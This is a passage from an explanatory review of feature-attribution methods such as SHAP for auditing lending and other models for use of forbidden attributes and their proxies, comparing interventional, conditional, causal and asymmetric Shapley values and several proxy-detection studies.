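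In the first set of experiments, they retrained the model each time they changed the encoding. With fewer age ranges, age generally became less important in the income model, and its rank sometimes changed by as much as 20 places. Such a large shift is possible with only eight inputs because the software gives each category of an input, such as each occupation, its own column. When they recorded race only as White or not, its average attribution fell slightly, but the share of people for whom race ranked first fell sharply.

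A model trained on coarser ages has less information about age and may really depend on it less, so these results don't show that SHAP was wrong.

The second set of experiments is more troubling for auditors, because it kept the model fixed and changed only the data given to SHAP. (One passage in the paper's formal description contradicts this and describes the model as trained on the altered data.) For one person in the income data, age had an attribution of 0.99 and ranked first. The researchers then divided ages into 12 equal ranges and replaced each person's age with the median in its range. Age's attribution fell to 0.37 and its rank to fifth. Range boundaries chosen by a search to hide age mostly hid it better than equal ranges did. In the insurance data, merging White and Black people into one category brought the attribution of race close to zero.

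Part of the explanation is that grouping can turn a rare value into a common one. A 30-year-old may be unusual among a lender's customers, while "under 50" describes most of them, so more background cases match. In the extreme case, a file records both sexes with the code for men. Every applicant then matches every background case, and sex gets an attribution of zero for everyone, although the lender's model still subtracts 0.3 from women's scores.

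An auditor with the lender's original decisions can catch some of this. By completeness, a person's attributions plus the average background score should equal the score the lender gave. In the altered file, a woman who earns 60,000 has a total of 0.6, but the lender gave her 0.3. Hwang, Bell and colleagues measured only how often the total led to the same yes-or-no prediction as the original model. In the income data, the two agreed 88.6% of the time with two age ranges and about 94.6% with seven. With merged racial categories, they agreed at least 98% of the time in both data sets. Comparing full scores is stricter, since a wrong total can still fall on the same side of the threshold as the correct score.

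Encoding an attribute in several columns can also split its effect among them. Suppose the lender stores sex in two columns, and the model subtracts 0.15 if "female" is 1 and another 0.15 if "male" is 0. With a man as the baseline, each column gets an attribution of −0.15 for a woman, half of the total effect of −0.30. Hwang, Bell and colleagues add up the attributions of all the columns that encode race, and an auditor should do the same for sex.

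### What an audit report needs to state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, which covers the definition of the inputs, the reference data, the treatment of absent inputs and the sampling. Their example for a credit-risk model specifies 14 input columns and 1,000 reference rows from the training data. That would not be enough to audit the lender, because a reader who knows only that sex got an attribution of −0.03 for women, with 1,000 training rows as the reference, can't tell how much the model penalizes women. The penalty is 0.3 if 90% of the reference rows are women and 0.06 if half are.

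| What to state | Why it matters for the lender |
|---|---|
| The baseline's sex, or the share of each sex in the background data | The same penalty can give a woman −0.3, −0.03 or 0 |
| Whom the average covers, with separate figures for each group | An overall average of 0.006 can hide an average of 0.297 among women |
| How many background rows the auditor used, who chose them and how | A random sample of 100 may contain no women |
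| Whether the method is interventional or conditional | The two can differ when sex is correlated with other inputs |
| How the data encoded sex in training and in the explanation, and whether the auditor added up its columns | A single code for both sexes makes every attribution zero |
| Whether the totals match the scores the lender actually gave | A mismatch can reveal altered inputs |

An adequate entry for the lender might read: "We used interventional SHAP to measure the attribution to sex, which is a single yes/no column in both training and explanation. For the background, the auditor drew 1,000 applicants at random, 90% of them women. The average attribution to sex is −0.03 for women and +0.27 for men. All totals match the lender's recorded scores." A reader can then calculate that the average gap between the sexes is 0.3.

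## Which Shapley value should be used when inputs are correlated?

An auditor has to report which version of SHAP produced the attributions, because the interventional and conditional versions can give different answers about whether a model uses an input. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the two versions give the same values when the inputs are statistically independent. Forbidden attributes such as race are rarely independent of the permitted inputs, so the auditor usually has to choose between them.

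### One population, two sets of attributions

Suppose again that group A always equals district Z, half the people are in each group, and a lender's score is Z. We want to explain the score of 1 for a person at (1, 1). The average score is 1/2, so the attributions must add up to 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

Interventional SHAP sets A to 1 and draws the district from the whole population. The average score stays at 1/2, so A contributes nothing if it joins first. If A joins second, Z has already brought the score to 1, and A again contributes nothing. A gets 0 and Z gets 0.5.

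Conditional SHAP draws the district only from people with A = 1, and all of them live in district 1. The average score therefore rises from 0.5 to 1 when A joins first. A adds nothing when it joins second, so it gets the average of 0.5 and 0, which is 0.25. Z also gets 0.25, by the same argument. The table adds the other two lenders from the earlier example.

| Model | Interventional: A | Interventional: Z | Conditional: A | Conditional: Z |
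|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Z | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (A + Z)/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the second row, with different letters, to show that conditional SHAP violates the dummy axiom. This is consistent with Shapley values satisfying the axiom for every v, because the axiom concerns inputs that never change v, and in the conditional version v depends on the data as well as on the model. Learning that someone is in group 1 changes the best guess of that person's score, so A changes v even though the model never reads A.

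The conditional attributions are the same in all three rows because the three lenders' scores agree for every real person, and conditional SHAP uses only the scores of real people. An auditor who relies on conditional SHAP would wrongly conclude that the lender who reads only the district also reads the group flag. The interventional attributions match the formulas. They show that model Z does not read the group flag, though its scores still separate the groups perfectly.

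### How large the false attributions can get

Conditional SHAP can be just as wrong for a case with unusual values as it is when inputs are perfectly correlated. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example of a model that squares y and ignores x.

| Share of cases | x | y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| about half | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| about half | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The average score is about 2.5, so the rare case scores 22.5 above average. It is the only kind of case with x = 5, so knowing x determines the score as precisely as knowing y does. Conditional SHAP splits the 22.5 equally, giving the unused input 11.25.

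The same thing happens whenever each of a person's values is unique in the data. Whichever input is added first identifies the person and is credited with the whole difference, so all inputs get equal attributions, whatever the model computes. This is common, since incomes recorded to the cent are mostly unique.

Sundararajan and Najmi also fitted a linear model of disease progression to data on 442 diabetes patients. Of the ten inputs, the model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional SHAP gave nonzero attributions to all seven unused inputs, including age and sex, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, conditional SHAP gave all ten inputs equal attributions. A common fix is to treat patients as matching if their values are close. Sundararajan and Najmi tried tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations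 and got different attributions, with no clear reason to prefer either.

The sign of a conditional attribution can also mislead. Suppose the score is 100x + y, and the data contain (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often. For a person with x = 1, raising y from 0 to 1 raises the score by 1 but lowers y's attribution from about +16 to about −8. This happens because y = 0 guarantees x = 1 in these data, and x affects the score much more than y does.

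### The case for intervening

Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional version with an argument from causal inference. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the values that someone enters into the model. Whatever links group and district in the world, inside the computer the entered values alone produce the score. To find out what an entry does, one should set it by hand and leave the other entries as they come. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" marks a value set by intervention,

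E[score | do(x_S)] = average of f(x_S, r outside S) over the background cases r,

which is exactly the v(S) of interventional SHAP. The intervention cuts the links between the inputs in S and the rest, but preserves the correlations among the rest. It requires no knowledge of how group and district influence each other in real life.

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with conditional averages and used interventional averages only as an approximation, assuming that the inputs are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the conditional definition is wrong and that SHAP should use the interventional averages. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately. They note that the developers of TreeExplainer, the SHAP tool for decision trees, had already changed it to follow the interventional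 approach.

I find no good reply to this argument for an auditor who asks whether a model reads a forbidden column.

It covers only that question, though, because by design it ignores how attributes affect one another in the world, which causal non-use concerns.

### The case for staying on the data

Interventional averages require the model to score people who don't exist. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data, where the method may combine "never married" from one person with "husband" from another. No such person appeared in the training data, and nobody has tested how the model scores one.

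*Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) presents this as the clearest reason to avoid the interventional version, and supports the argument with an experiment on outlier detection. The researchers generated 10,000 artificial cases with 20 inputs each. In 99% of the cases, all the inputs were noisy readings of one hidden yes/no value. In the other 1%, the first five inputs were readings of the opposite value. A detector learned to find these outliers with 100% accuracy. The paper counts an explanation as correct if it gives the five largest attributions to the five deviant inputs. Interventional SHAP failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds when there was more. Conditional SHAP failed far less often. The interventional averages included many false alarms because mixing values from two normal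 cases can itself produce an outlier.

The experiment shows that interventional SHAP can misidentify what makes a case unusual. It is weaker evidence about what the detector computes, because the researchers graded the explanations against how they had created the outliers. If the detector does respond to the seventh input, a large attribution for that input is not a mistake.

In another experiment, which is closer to an audit, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its interventional attribution for sex was zero, but the conditional attributions of the two networks were similar. They conclude that the interventional version hides a gender bias that both networks share.

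Whether the zero is an error depends on what the auditor wanted to know. If the new network no longer reads the sex column and relies on inputs such as "husband" instead, then zero is the right answer about functional use, and it says nothing about whether men and women get different scores. (Behaviour off the data can also produce a zero for an input that the model does read, as in the earlier population where every attribution of A was zero.)

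Frye and colleagues also show that as a model's predictions approach the true probabilities, its conditional attributions come to measure how well each input predicts the outcome. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict from ten yes/no inputs whether people had taken LSD. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the inputs and calculated how much accuracy each input added on average. The results agreed with the conditional attributions of the original forest. Frye and colleagues count this agreement in favour of the conditional version, and it is useful to someone studying drug use, but it should worry an auditor because forests other than the one being audited produced nearly the same numbers.

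Conditional SHAP is also hard to compute. With many inputs, few or no real cases match a given person, so the auditor has to train a second model to estimate the missing averages, and that model's errors enter the attributions.

### Letting the purpose decide, and some compromises

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen et al., 2020) argues that the choice should depend on the purpose. A loan applicant who wants to know how a bank's model would respond if an entry on the application changed needs interventional SHAP. A biologist who uses a model to learn which genes are associated with a disease may prefer conditional SHAP. By this standard, an audit of functional use requires the interventional version.

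Elizabeth Kumar and co-authors object to both versions in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). The interventional version depends on impossible combinations of inputs, and the conditional version changes when someone adds a redundant input. A dishonest lender could easily use the second problem to make an input look less important. Suppose a lender's score is A, and the lender adds nine columns that always equal A but that the model ignores. Knowing any one of the ten columns is enough to know the score, so conditional SHAP gives each of them 0.05, whereas A alone would have had 0.5. The interventional attribution of A stays at 0.5.

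Later proposals try to combine the two versions. Chih-Kuan Yeh and co-authors (2022) propose a joint baseline, which multiplies the model's score for each mixed case by the probability of that case. Impossible cases then contribute zero, so nobody can manipulate the attributions by changing how the model scores them. But the three lenders differ only in how they score impossible cases. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the person at (1, 1) gets 0.25 for A and 0.25 for Z from all three, so the method wrongly implies that model Z uses A, just as conditional SHAP does.

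Frye, Rowat and Feige keep the conditional averages but drop the symmetry axiom, so that they can require causes to be added before their effects. In their model of census incomes, marital status and relationship (such as "husband") had equal conditional attributions because the two are so tightly correlated, although interventional SHAP showed that the model depended more on marital status. Sex had a fairly small attribution. When age, sex, race and native country had to be added before the other inputs, sex had the largest attribution, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

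That is informative about sex and income, but the choice of order can determine an audit's result. In the A and Z population, A gets 0.5 under all three models if it joins first, and 0 under all three if Z joins first, even for the model that uses only the group flag.

No method that uses only the scores of real people can tell the lenders apart, because those scores are identical. An auditor has to run the models on mismatched people, however odd such people are. If the auditor first shuffles each column separately, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend for other reasons, the inputs become independent, and conditional and interventional SHAP give the same values.

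### What happens when the model is retrained

Correlation causes a different difficulty when a developer trains the same kind of model more than once. Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads, three independent researchers, study it in *The Attribution Impossibility* (May 2026). They consider rankings of inputs by overall importance, such as the average absolute SHAP value, and define three properties that one might want:

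- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one input above another whenever that model gives the first a larger attribution.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of inputs, without ties.

Their theorem is that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two training runs put some pair of inputs in opposite orders. A complete ranking must place one of the two inputs above the other. A stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

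The proof is short, so the interesting question is how often training produces such reversals. If two inputs are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each should receive the larger attribution in half the runs, ignoring ties. The researchers estimate the size of the gap within a single run by adding modelling axioms for gradient boosting, which builds a sequence of decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. They assume that an input's attribution is proportional to how often the trees split on it, and that the first tree can pick any input in a correlated group. With T trees and a correlation of ρ, they assume that the input picked first gets T/(2 − ρ²) splits and each of the others gets (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²), which makes the first input's attribution 1/(1 − ρ²) times as large as each of the others'.

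At a correlation of 0.95, this formula predicts a ratio of 10.3, but in the researchers' simulations the ratio was 2.2 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth three. The axioms therefore predict the size of the effect poorly, though the impossibility theorem doesn't depend on them.

The researchers also surveyed 77 public data sets, training 20 boosted models on each with different random seeds. They called a data set unstable if at least one pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 had the less common order in at least 3 of the 20 models (more than 10%). They found 52 unstable data sets (68%), including 12 of the 34 with fewer than 20 inputs and 40 of the other 43.

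They describe 68% as a conservative lower bound, because a pair whose true rate is 10% often goes undetected with only 20 models. They put the chance of detecting such a pair at 32% in some places and about 60% in another, but their calculation supports 32%. The count can also be too high, because a pair with a true rate of only 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, and one pair that crosses it is enough to make a data set count as unstable. Data sets with more inputs have more pairs, which may explain part of the difference between small and large data sets.

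For two inputs to reverse order, they must be similar in importance as well as correlated. In loan data from Lending Club, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and their order did not change.

The paper proves that conditional SHAP is not generally exempt from the theorem when two inputs have equal causal effects and symmetric causal roles. Its experiments on this point don't test conditional SHAP because, as the researchers acknowledge, they used the SHAP software's interventional mode. In the A and Z population, however, conditional SHAP is perfectly stable. It gives 0.25 and 0.25 whichever of the three lenders the training produces, so its values can't be used to tell the lenders apart.

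The paper's remedy, DASH, averages each input's importance over many separately trained models and reports interchangeable inputs as tied. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, pairs of correlated inputs changed order in 48% of comparisons between single models, and in under 1% when the researchers averaged over 25 models. In real data on tumour cells, the rate for perimeter and area fell only from 45% to 30% with 25 models. It was zero with 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so they may have been comparing one average with itself. By their own formula, this pair needs about 120 models.

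### Are audits a coin toss?

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads conclude for regulators that SHAP-based audits for proxy discrimination are "provably unreliable" when inputs are strongly correlated, a condition called collinearity. They write that when a proxy and a permitted input have similar importance, the result of auditing a single model is a coin flip.

That probability is the chance that a newly trained model will rank the proxy higher, but an auditor examines a bank's existing model. Auditors who reach opposite verdicts on different models may both be right, as in the earlier example of the three lenders. *The Attribution Impossibility* acknowledges this when it discusses published SHAP rankings, describing a ranking that fails to replicate as "not wrong" about its own model.

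The audit in the theorem also uses an odd criterion, flagging a proxy if it ranks above some permitted input. If one model gives the proxy 0.26 and the permitted input 0.24, and another model reverses these values, the audit flags the proxy only in the first model, although both models use it and so break a rule against using it.

Averaging over an ensemble can make an audit of a deployed model worse. If half the training runs produce model A and half produce model Z, the average attribution of the group flag is 0.25, which is unfair to a bank that deployed model Z. If only one run in 25 produces model A and the bank deploys that one, the average is 0.02, and many auditors would clear the bank even though it scores people by group alone. The researchers recommend that, for debugging a deployed model, its own SHAP values be reported beside the average, with a warning about instability.

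Chance can determine which of two correlated inputs a model relies on, and this matters when an auditor has no access to the deployed model and trains a substitute, as Jain and colleagues did for COMPAS. The substitute may rely on race where the original relies on a correlated input, or the reverse, and its attributions can't reveal which. A bank that retrains its model every few months has a similar problem. In a simulation of 6,602 rejected loan applicants, 43% would have received a different main reason for the rejection under at least one of 25 equally trained models. Each reason may have been accurate for the model it came from, but the bank can't assume it holds for the next model. The same is true of a finding that the model doesn't use race.

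## Can attribution detect proxies for a forbidden attribute?

Many developers delete the forbidden column, such as race, before training, so there is no race input to receive an attribution. If an auditor adds the column back as an input that the model ignores, interventional SHAP correctly gives it zero. But the model may still reconstruct race from permitted inputs. The lender who reads only the district does this in a town where district and group always match.

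The attributions of the permitted inputs don't reveal this by themselves. Suppose the lender also operates in a second town, where half of each group lives in each district. The district gets an attribution of +0.5 or −0.5 in both towns. In the first town the scores separate the groups perfectly, and in the second they are unrelated to group. An auditor needs to know each person's group to tell the towns apart.

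Group data aren't enough to detect proxies without the model, either. Raskutti and colleagues describe a criterion called proxy fairness, which treats an input as harmless if it carries no information about the protected attribute beyond what the other inputs carry. If a file contains both a postcode and a district code, and each reveals the group, both pass this test because neither adds information about the group beyond what the other provides.

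### Which input causes the gap between groups?

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, combine the two sources of information. Their method replaces one input with a random draw from its values in the population, keeps the other inputs fixed, and measures how much a chosen quantity changes. In their example, a moving company's classifier hires 20% of women. Randomizing the gender input doesn't change that rate, but randomizing lifting ability raises it, so lifting ability has more influence on whether women get hired.

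To look for proxies, the auditor measures how much each feature contributes to the gap in acceptance rates between groups. In the first town, randomizing the district cuts the gap from 1 to 0, which identifies the district as its source. In the second town, the groups have the same acceptance rate, so there is no gap to explain.

Replacing one input at a time fails when proxies are redundant. Suppose three inputs each equal the group flag, and the model follows the majority. Randomizing any one of them never changes a decision, so each has zero measured influence even though the gap between groups is 1. Datta, Sen and Zick therefore also define the influence of a set of inputs, and they use the Shapley value, among other rules, to average an input's contribution over many sets. But no version that measures the gap can detect the use of race when that use produces no gap.

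### Proxy use inside the model

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of such a model. A bank serves four postcodes, two white and two black. It also knows whether each applicant's interest in a loan is high or low, and this interest is unrelated to race. The table compares three lending rules, with attributions calculated assuming that all combinations of postcode and interest are equally common. The masked rule is one way to build the paper's example.

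| Rule | Who gets a loan | Gap between groups | Average absolute attribution of postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redlining | Both white postcodes | 1 | 0.5 |
| Harmless | One white and one black postcode | 0 | 0.5 |
| Masked | White postcodes with high interest, black postcodes with low interest | 0 | 0.25 |

The masked bank offers loans to the black applicants who are least likely to accept them. Its attribution for postcode is the smallest, and the harmless bank's is the same as the redlining bank's.

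Datta and colleagues look inside the program instead. They define proxy use as an intermediate result that is both associated with the protected attribute and influential on the output. For an intermediate result U and an attribute A, the strength of the association is

1 − [H(U|A) + H(A|U)] / H(U, A)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It equals 1 when each reveals the other and 0 when they are independent. The influence of U is the probability that swapping one applicant's U for a random applicant's changes the output. In the masked bank, the step that checks for a white postcode has an association of 1 and an influence of 0.5. The harmless bank's check for its two chosen postcodes has an association of 0.

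The association has to run both ways because a model's many inputs, taken together, can nearly always predict race, so a one-way test would flag almost every model. This protection weakens once the auditor accepts imperfect proxies. The harmless bank's raw postcode reveals race, and knowing race narrows four postcodes to two, which gives an association of 0.5. The postcode's influence is also 0.5. Any association threshold below 0.5 would flag this bank, yet the associations in real models can be much smaller. In a decision tree that Datta and colleagues trained on Japanese credit data without the gender column, the first step checked whether the applicant was jobless, and its association with gender was only 0.020.

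A human judge makes the final decision on each detected proxy. The judge might excuse the use of joblessness because it bears on creditworthiness. In a decision tree trained on census incomes without gender, the first step used a relationship field whose values included "husband" and "wife". A judge would probably reject that use because those values reveal gender.

Why does the method need the program's code? Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on inputs and outputs can satisfy four reasonable requirements:

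- A model that functionally uses the attribute has proxy use.
- Replacing an input with a perfect copy computed from other inputs doesn't remove proxy use.
- Adding or removing an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- A model whose inputs are independent of the attribute has no proxy use.

The requirements conflict in the A and Z population. A model that returns 1 if group and district differ functionally uses the group, so it has proxy use. If we replace the group with a copy of the district, the model compares the district with itself and always returns 0, but by the second requirement it still has proxy use. By the third, we can delete the district, which leaves a constant with no inputs, and by the fourth, that constant has no proxy use.

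Analyzing a program's code avoids the contradiction, but can give different results for two programs that compute the same function. A dishonest lender could therefore rewrite a program to hide a proxy, a case that Datta and colleagues exclude. Their software handles decision trees, rule lists and linear models, but not deep neural networks. It can also miss weak proxies that are influential only when many of them are combined.

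### Removing all information about the attribute

An auditor without the code can alter the data instead. In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) change the permitted inputs until none of them reveals the attribute, run the original model on the altered data, and measure how much accuracy it loses. They call this loss the attribute's indirect influence.

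For a numerical input and two groups, the alteration preserves each person's rank within their group. If the median income is 30,000 in one group and 50,000 in the other, the median earner's income in each group is changed to 40,000. Averaging this way at every rank gives both groups the same income distribution while changing the values as little as possible.

Adler and colleagues tested proxy detection on 6,000 artificial items with three inputs that were multiples of one another. Their decision tree used only the first input. Scrambling one column at a time identified only that input as important, but removing the information in any of the three reduced the tree's accuracy from 100% to between 50% and 53%.

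In census data, scrambling the sex or race column changed essentially none of a decision tree's income predictions. Removing all information about sex changed 13% of them, and removing information about race changed 8%. These figures are hard to interpret because removing information about a survey weight, which has no obvious bearing on income, changed 17%. Some of the changes probably come from disturbing the data rather than from the loss of relevant information.

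The procedure also alters each input separately, so it can miss combinations. Suppose every file contains a random digit, 0 or 1, and a code that equals the group flag if the digit is 0 and its opposite if the digit is 1. Neither input alone reveals the group, so the procedure leaves both unchanged and reports no influence, even if the model combines them to recover the group. Randomizing either input would reveal that the model does this, because the gap between groups would disappear.

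A nonzero result doesn't necessarily mean a lender has done something wrong. If incomes differ between racial groups, removing information about race from the data also changes the income values, so a lender that relies on income will usually show an indirect influence of race, even if it has good reasons to use income.

### Adding a causal graph

Shapley values can also give credit to an attribute that the model never reads, if the auditor states what causes what. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define v(S) as the average score after an intervention in the world that sets the attributes in S, with everything downstream free to respond. (Interventional SHAP changes only the entries in the model's input.)

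The table gives the attribution to group for a person in group 1 and district 1 when the model's score equals the district number. Asymmetric Shapley values, introduced in the previous section, use conditional averages and add known causes before their effects.

| Why group and district match | Interventional | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group determines district | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
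| A third factor determines both | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| District determines group | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Only the asymmetric and causal values differ between rows, and the auditor can't tell from the records which row is true. The method of Heskes and colleagues requires the auditor to supply at least a rough causal order, though not a full causal graph. For correlated attributes with no order between them, the auditor must also say whether a common cause or mutual influence links them.

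Causal Shapley values split an attribute's contribution into a direct part, from changing the attribute's own entry, and an indirect part, from the resulting changes in other inputs. The direct part is always zero for a model that ignores the attribute, so an auditor can separate direct use of the attribute from reliance on its effects.

The total is less useful as a test of causal non-use. In the insurance example, the price X − A never changes with a driver's group because the taste for red cars, X, rises in step with the group flag A. Yet if half the drivers are in each group, the causal Shapley value of A is −0.25 for someone in group 1. This is because half the joining orders fix X before adding A, which blocks the change in X that would cancel the effect of A. Adding A first gives the correct answer of zero.

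An auditor can also use asymmetric values to exempt some pathways. Frye and colleagues simulated two admissions systems in which women mostly applied to the more competitive department. In the first, department choice explained the whole gap in admission rates. In the second, men also benefited from referrals missing from the data. They treated department choice as a legitimate route for gender to affect admission, so they added department before gender. Gender's attribution was then zero in the first system and nonzero in the second.

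Both models had gender as an input. If the university had deleted that column, gender would have received zero attribution in both, because test scores were unrelated to gender and the department was already known. The second model would still have learned part of the men's advantage by giving too much weight to the department that men preferred.

### What deleting the column does to the other inputs

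*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) calls this shift induced discrimination. In its example, loan clerks set interest rates at (base rate − x₁ − z), where x₁ is the applicant's relative salary and z is higher for white applicants. The clerks ignore the postcode, x₂, but its correlation with race is r. A regression trained on their decisions without the race column learns (base rate − x₁ − r·x₂). If r is 0.5 and the variables are standardized, an applicant whose postcode is one standard deviation poorer than average pays 0.5 more.

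The attribution of 0.5 for that postcode doesn't show why the model uses it. To find out, Grabowicz and colleagues compare the model with one trained with the race column included. The postcode's attribution in that second model is zero, so the whole 0.5 results from deleting the race column. They make this comparison with SHAP and with a simpler measure, the average change in output when one input changes and the others are drawn from the population.

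In simulations where two permitted inputs and the protected attribute all affected the outcome, the first input's influence on a model trained without the attribute grew as the correlation between that input and the attribute rose from 0 to 1. Some methods designed to make models fair also caused distortions. In a second simulation, where the first input had no effect on the outcome, models trained under fairness constraints relied on it more as its correlation with the attribute rose.

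Their remedy is to train the model with the protected attribute and then average its predictions over the attribute's values in the population. In the loan example, this replaces each applicant's z with the average z, and the model doesn't use the postcode. On COMPAS, German credit and census data, the inputs most correlated with the attribute had about as much influence in the averaged models as in the full model. Most of the alternatives had smaller gaps between groups, but they either used the protected attribute or changed the influence of a correlated input, and their accuracy was significantly lower. The experiments used only logistic regression, and for COMPAS the researchers deleted 500 favourable outcomes for African-Americans to make the bias easier to see.

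The comparison works only if the full model can separate race from its proxies. If district and race always match, the data can't determine how much weight belongs to each. The method also assumes that the data include every relevant factor. If race stands in for unrecorded wealth, the full model's weight on race will include the effect of wealth.

### How much reliance does the evidence support?

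*Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) instead compares a model's reliance on a proxy with the proxy's value as evidence. Wu and Xiao showed language models pairs of simulated patients and asked which patient should get priority. Some fields always predicted risk. Others, the proxies, varied with the patient's hidden group, which never appeared in the prompt and did not itself affect risk.

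Wu and Xiao change one patient's proxies to the values that patient would have had in the other group and keep everything else fixed. They define reliance as the resulting percentage-point change in the probability that the model chooses that patient. This extends the flip test from a forbidden flag to the fields linked to it.

The language model's reliance on the proxies was compared with that of two references, the true rule that generated the risks and a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the same 80 labelled examples the model saw. A model has excess reliance if it relies on the proxies more than the reference does, and a shortfall if it relies on them less.

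With 80 examples and 12 fields, all four language models relied substantially on proxies that predicted nothing, while the regression's average reliance on them was zero (second column of the table). The other columns come from a test in which the researchers sorted each of these useless proxies into four categories and showed the categories either as levels 1 to 4 or as arbitrary two-letter codes.

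| Model | Reliance on useless numbers | Ordered levels | Arbitrary codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 7.3 | 2.0 |

Second, the models hardly adjusted when the proxies became useful. As the regression's reliance rose from 0 to 23 points, the reliance of Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen rose on average by only 0.05 points for each one-point rise in the regression's. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the proxies were useless and 21 when the regression's was 23. An audit that measured only the size of the effect would treat these cases alike, even though DeepSeek's reliance was almost all excess in the first case and about right in the second.

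Third, the models relied more on ordered levels than on arbitrary codes with the same information. The difference was clear for three models, but for DeepSeek it could have been due to chance. The models seem to treat a higher level as a sign of greater need.

Fourth, accuracy was a poor indicator of reliance. In one condition with 12 fields, the models' reliance differed by 16.7 points while their accuracy differed by about two points.

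In a test with real hospital records, Sonnet's choices barely changed when the researchers swapped patients' insurer and admission source for values typical of the other racial group. But when they made Medicaid coverage predictive and switched patients from private insurance to Medicaid, Sonnet's choices moved by 40.3 points, compared with 10.4 under the true rule.

### When does reliance on a useful input become forbidden use?

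In the loan example, the model trained without race charges applicants from poorer postcodes more, and so does any regression fitted to the same salaries, postcodes and rates. The evidence supports this reliance on postcode by Wu and Xiao's standard, but all of it is induced discrimination by the standard of Grabowicz and colleagues. The standards don't conflict in Wu and Xiao's simulation, because the hidden group there has no effect of its own on the outcome.

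When the training data record past human decisions, comparison with a full model seems the better standard, since a proxy may predict those decisions only because the people who made them discriminated. Wu and Xiao's reference is still useful as an upper limit on the reliance a lender can defend by pointing to the proxy's predictive value. Wu and Xiao say their audit doesn't settle whether a given use is lawful or fair.

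All these methods require information that a list of attributions doesn't contain.

| Method | What the auditor must supply |
|---|---|
| Influence on the gap between groups | Each person's group |
| Proxy use | Each person's group, the model's code, and thresholds for association and influence |
| Indirect influence | Each person's group |
| Causal Shapley values | Each person's group, a causal order, and the reason for any remaining correlations |
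| Asymmetric Shapley values | Each person's group and a causal order or a list of legitimate pathways |
| Induced discrimination | Each person's group and a second model trained with the attribute |
| Reliance against a reference | How the fields differ between groups, and outcomes to fit the reference |

The auditor also has to judge which inputs are legitimate, and that judgment can determine the result. In the first admissions system of Frye and colleagues, gender's attribution is zero if the auditor considers department choice a legitimate reason for different admission rates. Otherwise, the auditor adds gender first, and its attribution for the same model is nonzero.

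## Can attribution show that a network does not use a forbidden concept?

Methods for detecting proxies start from named inputs, such as a postcode. The inputs of an X-ray model are pixels, and no pixel is a proxy for race by itself. Yet Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists cannot do. They measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a random patient from the group scores higher than a random patient from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. For Black patients, the networks reached between 0.95 and 0.99. (A journal published the final version as *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022).)

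The researchers then tried to find which parts of the image the networks used to predict race. Five radiologists studied heat maps of the most influential regions and found no consistent location. Covering the highlighted regions left the AUROC above 0.86. The researchers also divided each image into nine squares and retrained the network with each square removed in turn. The AUROC for White patients was 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square was missing. A network given only one square still reached between 0.60 and 0.88. Because the network can do without any single square, a method that removes one region at a time would score every square as unimportant.

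Heat maps work better when the concept has a location in the image. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, a study of heart scans, heat maps highlighted fat under the skin and image artefacts outside the heart. Accuracy stayed high when the heart was deleted from the images, which supports the maps.

### Where the model looks and what it sees there

Completeness guarantees that the pixels' attributions add up to the whole difference in score, but a concept's contribution can be spread over so many pixels that nobody notices it. Suppose one hospital's scanner brightens each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01, and a model adds up the brightness of all pixels and divides by 100. The scanner raises the score by 1, but each pixel's attribution is only 0.0001, so the attribution map is a uniform faint grey. The attributions add up to 1, but a patient with denser tissue could produce the same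 total.

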